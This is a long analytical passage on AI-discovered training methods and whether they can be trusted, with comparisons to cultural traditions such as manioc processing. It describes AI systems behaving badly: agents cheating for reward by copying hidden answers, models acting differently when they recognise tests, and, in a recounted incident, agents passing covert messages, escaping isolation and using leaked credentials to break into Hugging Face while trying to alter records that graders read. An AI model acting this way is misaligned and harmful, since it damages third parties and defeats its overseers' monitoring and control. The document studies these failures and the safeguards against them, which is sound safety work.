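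DeepMind released Disco103, so others can study it. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it to train agents that had to cooperate with a partner that was also learning. To check whether a better team score meant a better agent, they also tested the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the trained agent and untrained partner scored 0.12 lower than the pair had at the start. The partner's learning had hidden this decline.

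With eight times as much training, the rule overtook MAPPO, a standard human-designed method, on the same navigation task. In a simulated kitchen where two cooks have to avoid blocking each other, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li attribute the rule's weaknesses partly to the way it treats the partner as someone who won't learn in response. They base this on disturbing the partner's behaviour and watching the effects, and on games simple enough to calculate exactly. They call their five main findings "laws", which is too strong a word for results from a handful of simulated tasks.

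Luo and Li had every number in the rule but still had to study it by changing the conditions and recording the response, much as a pharmacologist studies an unfamiliar drug. Gaspard has also experimented with replacing the human-designed games in DeepMind's framework with 16 environments made from randomly generated neural networks. It is unclear whether rules learned this way can become competitive, but if they do, people will have designed even less of the process.

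People have sometimes turned a learned rule into one they could understand. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a search for a single function, the "drift", within a mathematical framework that already covered the widely used algorithm PPO. The drift function discourages an agent from changing its behaviour too much at once. The researchers analysed the learned function and wrote a short formula with the same main features, which performed as well as the best existing methods on simulated robots. They had little to work out because theory already covered the rest of the algorithm and the learned function depended on only two quantities, which they could plot, whereas DiscoRL's meta-network takes in far more.

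A more general approach is to record a learned rule's outputs for many inputs and have software search for a formula that gives the same outputs. The software can favour simple formulas, which are easier to read. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that agents in its tests consistently learned better with whichever formula copied the learned rule most closely, so the researchers chose that one over simpler formulas.

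### Programs that language models rewrite

A search can also produce ordinary computer code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for this. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change and writes a function that scores the results. Language models receive some of the earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. The system runs each new program, scores it and stores it in a database, from which it draws examples for the next round. It starts with tests that need little computing and runs more demanding ones only on the programs that pass. One evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.

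This is closer to cultural evolution than the meta-network is, because it scores many variants and copies the better ones more often. The proposals are not random, because the language model making them was trained on a great deal of human code. The result is a program that people can read.

One program assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take new jobs, even if its processors are idle, so a poor choice wastes capacity. The program gives each available machine a score and sends the job to the machine with the highest one:

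score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the same for memory. A machine where the job would use half of each scores −3, and one where it would use 80 per cent of the processing capacity and 20 per cent of the memory scores −5.25. The formula ranks the first machine higher because the sum of the last two terms is smallest when the job uses both resources in equal proportion, so that neither is left over when the other runs out. Emptier machines also score higher. One where the job would use only a tenth of each scores −2.2.

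Anyone who knows school algebra can work this out, though the names in the code are misleading. The program calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which suggests that they measure what the job would leave over, but they measure what it would take. A reader who trusted the names would wrongly conclude that the formula favors filling machines up.

The team tested the formula in a simulator, then on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then across Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The formula does not show why it beats similar ones by that amount, which depends on the mix of jobs Google runs. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred it to a neural network trained for the task partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

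AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation that Google uses to train its Gemini models by changing how a large matrix multiplication is divided into smaller blocks. The researchers collected realistic problem sizes, gave the search half of them and kept the rest for testing. The new division made the calculation 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The search replaced weeks of engineering time according to Google DeepMind (2025), and several months according to the white paper. The change makes training faster without altering the mathematics, so people don't need to ask whether it affected the model in other ways.

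The search can also change how a program learns. To find new ways of multiplying matrices, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a training program, rewriting its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), starting values and other settings. In one comment on the code, the language models wrote that smaller starting values will encourage simpler solutions. In the next, they wrote that the program should increase the values slightly, which the code beneath does not do. The second comment may be left over from an earlier version. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, one fewer than the method that had stood since 1969. Anyone can check this method by algebra, so the mismatch did no harm, but people can rarely check a trained AI model in the same way.

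*RLDiscover* (2026) applies program search to training methods. The system starts from the code for three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and has language models edit several interacting parts together, giving more computing time to the versions that look promising. The evolved programs learned better than the originals and solved some tasks on which the starting version failed. The changes include loss functions that limit the effect of extreme errors and learning targets that change as training progresses, and the system's designers describe them as interpretable. Similar combinations appeared in separate searches and helped on other tasks, so they are less likely to be lucky finds.

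Readable code did not explain why batch normalization works, though. In 2015 engineers could read every line of it and knew exactly what it did to the signals, but the noise test later contradicted its inventors' explanation of why this helped. Researchers can experiment on the programs in *RLDiscover* to find out why they work, but those experiments still need to be done.

Other groups have built open versions of these systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several other open versions. People still do much of the work, especially deciding what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months and discovered constraints they had not thought to state, because the search kept producing invalid solutions.

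### Agents that do the research themselves

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a research project in which AI agents did most of the work. The paper comes from a programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models, including stating falsehoods under pressure and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken opinion.

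Four agents first survey the published research. Five others, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel on one bad behaviour. Each of the five proposes a training method, writes a short paper describing it, trains the target model for about 30 minutes and submits the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents can see each other's code and scores on a shared forum, and build on them for up to 48 hours.

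The evaluator measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed. If the model scored 0.4 out of 1 on a test before training and 0.7 after, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five tests (for three tests, the cube root of the product of the three results). A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. The evaluator also rejects methods that damage general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions, but only if the damage is statistically clear, so a small loss could pass.

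The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for exploiting loopholes in a goal), with 82 per cent for deception. A search may find methods that only suit its own tests, so Chen and colleagues also used a test the agents had never seen. The leading method improved the model on that test for all ten behaviours. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

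For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours from 28 researchers who had published on them, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues make both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

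People can understand these methods better than they can understand Disco103, partly because the agents mostly combined techniques that human researchers had already published. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposals were to train the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. For power-seeking, 95 per cent used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other.

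Each agent has to explain its method's motivation in a paper, and the system locks the text before any results arrive, so the agent can't invent a reason to fit the score. Another copy of Claude compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ in an important way. These rules let people know what an agent did and why it expected the method to work. But a clear motivation and good results, which Ioffe and Szegedy also had, don't show that the expectation was right, since a method can succeed for a reason its paper doesn't mention.

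Chen and colleagues found that larger sets of training examples did not improve scores. In one run, restricting the training objective made a bigger difference than restricting the data. They also tested the research system on sycophancy with parts of it removed. Without the shared forum, the best score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, and without the survey of earlier research it fell from 29.4 to 20.7. They ran each version only once, so these differences may be partly chance.

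The methods also grew more complicated during a run. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage, the more complicated ones had little advantage and sometimes did worse. This suggests that the agents copied some useless steps from earlier methods, much as people do when they copy a long recipe in full.

Few people read all of this work closely. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than the researchers could rerun, so Claude models also sorted the methods into families, rated their complexity and searched the records for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 cases. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

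Anthropic had already published experiments of this type. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

### How much of this work AI does at the laboratories

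Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) stated that the most advanced models were already contributing to the development of their successors. The available measurements all come from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is different from deciding what to try, and an estimate Anthropic published in September comes closer to measuring the latter. The company judged that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this estimate.

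OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. According to OpenAI's own measurements, the system can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully in four to eight hours.

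None of these figures isolates the design of training methods. The closest evidence is a smaller experiment that Chen and colleagues ran on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with only about 2,400 examples, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 could choose the data but not the method, and the score covered the same ten behaviours it was trying to improve.

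### Do people learn what machines discover?

In *Machine Culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI systems have begun to take part in cultural evolution. Recommendation systems affect whose behaviour people see and copy, chatbots pass on what they have learned from human writing, and game-playing programs produce strategies that no human had tried. Whether such strategies last depends on whether people can learn and teach them.

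An earlier experiment by Brinkmann's group, *Hybrid Social Learning in Human-Algorithm Cultural Transmission* (2022), suggested that people often can't retain what they learn from an algorithm. People who came directly after an algorithm in a transmission chain did better at a planning task, but the gain soon disappeared down the chain as people returned to their usual habits.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a more durable result from an experiment with 1,155 participants. Each participant made ten moves along the links of a network, and each link changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early on, because they led to the links worth 400. People dislike losses, so few would try this on their own. A simple learning program did not have this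 bias, and it could practise on 1,000 networks in the five minutes a person took to practise on six.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Later generations were all human. Each later player saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a human or a machine. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90 per cent of second-generation players chose to learn from a machine. At least one person in every later generation used the strategy in nine of these populations, but it disappeared from the other six.

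This was payoff-biased copying. In a computer simulation where learners chose whom to copy at random instead of picking the highest scorer, adding machines no longer helped the population in the long run.

Brinkmann and colleagues also asked participants to describe their approach in writing. In the populations that had started with machines, between 30 and 50 per cent of people in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Some of the others had not learned the strategy at all, so the figure does not show how many people used it without being able to explain it. Nobody passed the descriptions on, so players learned by watching, and many then worked out the principle for themselves.

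They could do so because the strategy fits in one sentence. The paper mentions that Go players have improved since the program AlphaGo defeated the world champion Lee Sedol, and that chess grandmasters, after seeing a few examples, have used ideas extracted from a program. It contrasts these cases with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose predictions scientists use without having gained new intuitions about how proteins fold. Disco103 is more like AlphaFold, because researchers can train new agents with it but nobody has put its rule into words that a person could apply.

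However, Disco103 is an update rule in a computer file, so unlike the Polar Inuit's kayak, it does not depend on people who know how to make it. It will work as well as it does now for as long as somebody keeps the file and the software that runs it, even if nobody ever finds out why it works.

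## Whether AI-designed training methods meet the conditions that traditions met

An update rule stored in a computer file, such as Disco103, can outlast everyone who might have explained it, and the habit of resting manioc dough for two days can too. People have some grounds to trust the manioc habit because of how it survived. Many families tried it, they could notice at least some of its results, a bad batch did not end the tradition, and the roots stayed much the same from one generation to the next. AI-designed training methods meet some of these conditions better than any tradition did, and others much worse.

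Ali Rahimi compared machine learning with alchemy, Yann LeCun replied with the examples of telescopes and steam engines, and OpenAI now compares its safety documents with those of aviation and nuclear power. None of these comparisons involves food taboos or the preparation of staple roots. The parallel between a training method and such a tradition is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how closely the two match on each condition.

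### Many small trials and few large ones

The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' project at Anthropic produced 1,601 methods and recorded the results, and no tradition kept such records. Engineers can also train two models that differ only in the training method, whereas a Tukanoan family that rested its dough may have differed from its neighbours in diet or wealth as well.

AI laboratories can also detect small differences more easily than villages could. Telling a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk takes 2,300 cases in each group. A village could need centuries to collect that many, but a laboratory can put 2,300 questions to each of two models in a day.

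Those 2,300 answers all come from one trained model, though, so they give a lot of evidence about how that model behaves but test the training method only once. If a method produces a badly behaved model in one training run out of 20, three runs will all produce well-behaved models 86 per cent of the time.

A large search also finds winners by luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error of about two points, the top scorer will look about five points better than it is. Retesting the winner on new questions removes this bias. Chen and colleagues guarded against it with a test that the agents had never seen, a check that was missing when a village copied the family with the healthiest children.

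Full-size training runs cost too much to repeat often. If the industry had completed 30 of them without a serious failure, the rule for clean records would put the chance that the next one fails at no more than about 10 per cent. Ten thousand small runs without a failure would lower that limit to 3 in 10,000, but only for failures that can occur in a small run. If a method makes models deceptive only once they are capable enough to deceive, the small runs would not reveal it, because their models are not capable enough.

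The 10 per cent figure is too low for a new method, because engineers change their methods between large runs. If a method was used in only three of the 30 runs, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

Small training runs are useful evidence about large ones when results change gradually with size, because researchers can measure the trend and extend it. They can't do this for a behaviour that none of the small models shows.

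The speed of automated search is also a mixed benefit. Chen's agents could build on one another's results within hours. If a method causes harm that appears only after months of use, agents will have built later methods on it long before anybody notices the harm.

### A score that the tested model can affect

Every automated search keeps what raises a measured score, so the score guides the search as taste guides a cook. The score can be a better signal than taste because designers choose what it measures, whereas a Tukanoan cook cannot choose to taste small amounts of cyanide. Designers can also add a test for any side effect that worries them, as Chen and colleagues did when they rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general ability.

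However, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a manioc root tastes the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed natural. A model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting.

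The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

These numbers depend on details of the measurement. The models were more likely to judge conversations to be real use if Claude wrote them than if OpenAI's or Google's models did, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Li and colleagues corrected for this. More importantly, they measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that it considers whether it is being tested unprompted or acts on the answer.

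Other evidence suggests that some models both recognise tests and behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of remarks about being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training. These figures are a minimum for how often the model recognised a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition, and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed.

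Smaller models are worse at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that openly available models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance, and the best of the larger ones scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that humans scored in an earlier study. The score rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, whereas instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. Size alone may therefore matter less than results from closed models suggest. If training has this much influence, a training method can affect how well a model spots the tests people use to judge that method.

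A search could then select a method for the wrong reason. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.4 per cent. A new method that raises recognition to 80 per cent lowers the measured rate to 0.8 per cent without changing the model's behaviour in real use. The search would keep this method as a threefold improvement. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and real models are unlikely to behave perfectly in every test they recognise, but the search could not distinguish such a method from one that reduces misbehaviour in real use.

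The error can also go the other way. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse because it expects no consequences. OpenAI's alignment researchers say a model may also realise that its alignment is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. They add that, by the end of training focused on capabilities, the model's reasoning in some scenarios had become so elaborate that they could not easily say whether it thought it was in a test.

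A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to spotting tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Language models may similarly learn to do whatever the grader (the program that awards the reward) scores highly, instead of what the developer intended. As long as the grader gives high scores to the intended behavior, such a model behaves identically to one that learned what the developer intended, and ordinary scores can't distinguish them.

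To separate them, the researchers trained models on invented documents that made them believe the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want. They then counted how often the models followed the grader and how often they followed the users or developers. They did this with successive versions of a model from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and worked on the study, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training.

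This kind of experiment is also the best reply to the worry about scores. A rising score is weaker evidence about a model than a sweeter taste is about a root, because a model can respond to being tested. People can do something like changing what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. They also need to read its written reasoning, inspect its internal activity and check how it behaves in real use.

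### Failures that leave somebody to learn from them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The test required the agents to find and exploit security flaws in isolated environments, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Some agents looked for the answers to the test instead.

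The behaviour had begun months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs found that they could leave files for one another on a shared service that supplied software packages and began using it as a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. Staff traced it to the security test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

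From 8 July, agents used another flaw in the service to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and between 11 and 13 July used them to break into Hugging Face's systems and download four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This explanation applies whether a person or an AI system designed the training methods, so the incident is no evidence that AI-designed methods are more dangerous than others.

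Selection by reward can preserve cheating. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It copied the hidden original, submitted the copy and was rewarded, which made the behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later found that such cheating had increased over the training runs behind the main model, and that in one of those runs the agents had also increasingly probed computer systems outside their tasks. Training reinforced whatever scored well, much as bad remedies spread when people can see only who recovers.

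Both companies survived, and the failure left a detailed record. OpenAI could search millions of records of what its models had written and done, whereas a patient killed by a remedy can't warn anyone. The agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed what its monitors see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. At OpenAI's request, the analysis covers only 7 to 13 July and leaves out the earlier activity.

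People had also survived the earlier failures without learning enough from them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and says the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

Other companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI took months to report similar incidents. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports, starting with six cases. This should help, but a company that chooses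 which failures to publish can distort the record, as the Chinese scribes did when they recorded more successful rain rituals than failed ones.

Separate experiments protect a population only if the groups use different methods, and AI companies' methods may be too similar. Most designers of image networks adopted batch normalization within a few years of its publication. Anthropic has published the methods its agents found, and DeepMind has released Disco103 for anyone to use. OpenAI says that cheating for reward occurs in all current leading language models. We would expect similar incidents at four companies if they trained their models in similar ways, but similar tests of similarly capable models could produce the same pattern. Companies rarely describe their full training procedures, so outsiders cannot count the distinct lines of methods.

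Variety also protects only those who choose the methods. Hugging Face suffered the harm even though it had no say in how OpenAI trained its models.

A faulty model can also affect later models, because companies use models to write training data, grade other models' answers and teach smaller models. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped training the model mainly responsible and the models derived from it. Finding every derived model is harder if some of them learned only from data that the faulty model produced.

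The July failure was survivable, but that is little evidence of how bad the next one could be. The failures we can study are a biased sample because we survived them, just as anthropologists could visit only the groups that had lasted.

### Models more capable than the ones in the trials

A recipe that is safe for ordinary manioc can fail in a drought, when the roots become more poisonous. AI models change much faster than manioc does, and people change them deliberately. Chen and colleagues' selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is better evidence that they transfer than most recipes had when people took them to a new continent. But new models may also differ in ways other than size.

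Some improvements from training carry over to new conditions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models in realistic scenarios to show beneficial traits, and reported improvements across dozens of tests in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and lasted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. This supports trusting such methods beyond the conditions of their trials, although any improvement could look broader than it is if models recognise when they are being tested.

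Models with new abilities also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a difficult problem for a long time. When employees used it, it failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had not revealed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures and improved its monitoring before allowing limited use again. The old tests covered shorter tasks, and nobody had reason to test for failures they had never seen.

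Better behaviour in one model does not guarantee better behaviour in the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was more often dishonest about what it had done and more often acted without the user's permission. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which counts in favour of its checks, but they could do so because they already covered dishonesty and unauthorised actions.

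Understanding why a method works would help most in predicting when it will fail. Chemistry lets researchers predict when wetting manioc flour will not make it safe, but engineers have no comparable formula for how capable a model can become before a given training method stops working.

### Safeguards and what they cost

**Scaling up in stages** would narrow the gap between small trials and full-size runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes holding back the company's largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller models. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

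The computing needed for trial runs depends on how much the runs grow at each step. If each run uses ten times as much computing as the one before, all the trials together add about 11 per cent to the computing used by the final run. If each uses four times as much, the trials add about 33 per cent, and if each uses twice as much, they add about 100 per cent. Smaller steps make a new failure less likely to first appear in the final run, but they cannot rule it out, because that run is still larger than any trial.

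**Delayed checks** would test for harm after a method has passed its first tests. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 long sessions, 300 test sessions will miss it 97 per cent of the time, while 30,000 sessions of monitored use will reveal it about 95 per cent of the time. Limited use inside a company can therefore reveal failures that would be too expensive to find by testing. However, it exposes employees to those failures, and the company has to wait before it builds on the method. Companies that compete on release dates may be tempted to shorten the wait, as the women shortened the soaking of their manioc when traders were paying well.

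The comparison with traditions gives a reason to keep older training methods in use alongside new ones. A company that still trains some models the old way has a comparison group, which researchers lacked in Fiji, and can return to the old method if the new one fails. But it has to train extra models, which will probably score worse. The older method may also fail on newer models for reasons unrelated to the new method, so people would need to keep testing it too.

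**Explaining a method after adopting it** is less burdensome than waiting to use it until somebody understands it. Santurkar and her colleagues attempted this for batch normalization. Doing it for every method would take many researchers, since an automated search can produce methods faster than people can study them. An explanation can also mislead people, as the partial theories did in the wheel experiments.

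**Safety cases** combine these kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments for AI, thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. It says a safety case should instead be a checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

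On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the complexity added by each new level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include removing training tasks that reward cheating, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, storing records where nobody can alter them, and tracking whether models recognise tests. Recognition above a set threshold should block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

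One guideline would stop automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalised models for writing down a plan to cheat, training could favour models that cheat without writing it down, and people who read the reasoning would lose a warning sign. In traditional practices too, a signal used for selection may stop tracking the result that matters, so it's useful to reserve some signals for checking.

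Somebody also has to judge the safety case. The Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each one and that any of them could veto the run. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of managers responsible for training. Training systems should make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing data or grading other models, which would help with inherited faults. But the managers who review safety cases all work for the company that wants the run to succeed, and their independence depends on whether a veto harms their careers.

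Outside assessors could correct for this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work secretly against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Goodfire will study the models' internals, which might also help people explain methods after adopting them. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they provide less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

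These precautions take time and computing power. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it delayed other research while it moved work to more secure systems. It says the new requirements slow its releases, and it estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. These burdens are small compared with the harm from a serious failure, but a company bears them every time, while much of the harm from a failure may fall on others.

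### Must people understand a method before they use it?

Some people would object that these precautions still ask too much, and that a rule requiring full understanding would ban methods that people already use safely. The explanation for batch normalization is doubtful, for example, but this has caused no known harm. The rule would also ban many human-designed methods, since a method is no easier to understand because a human proposed it. In medicine, doctors would have let pellagra patients die if they had waited for the discovery of niacin's role before acting on Goldberger's findings about diet.

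This is a good argument against requiring full understanding, and the proposals for safety cases don't require it. A company could argue that an unexplained method is safe to use because people can check everything it produces, have tested it under the conditions in which it will run, or can contain and reverse any failure.

These arguments are easier to make for some methods than for others. When AlphaEvolve found a new way to divide up a matrix multiplication, engineers could check that the answer was unchanged. A mistake in an image-recognition network that uses batch normalization usually shows up as a wrong label. It is harder to check how a method affects a capable model's honesty, because the model may notice the check and change its behavior, whereas Goldberger's prisoners could not hide their rashes.

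A good record on tests is not enough for such a method, even if nobody can name a reason to distrust it. Its users could still rely on containment while they gather more evidence, but they would also need to test the containment. OpenAI believed in July that its agents were isolated from the internet.
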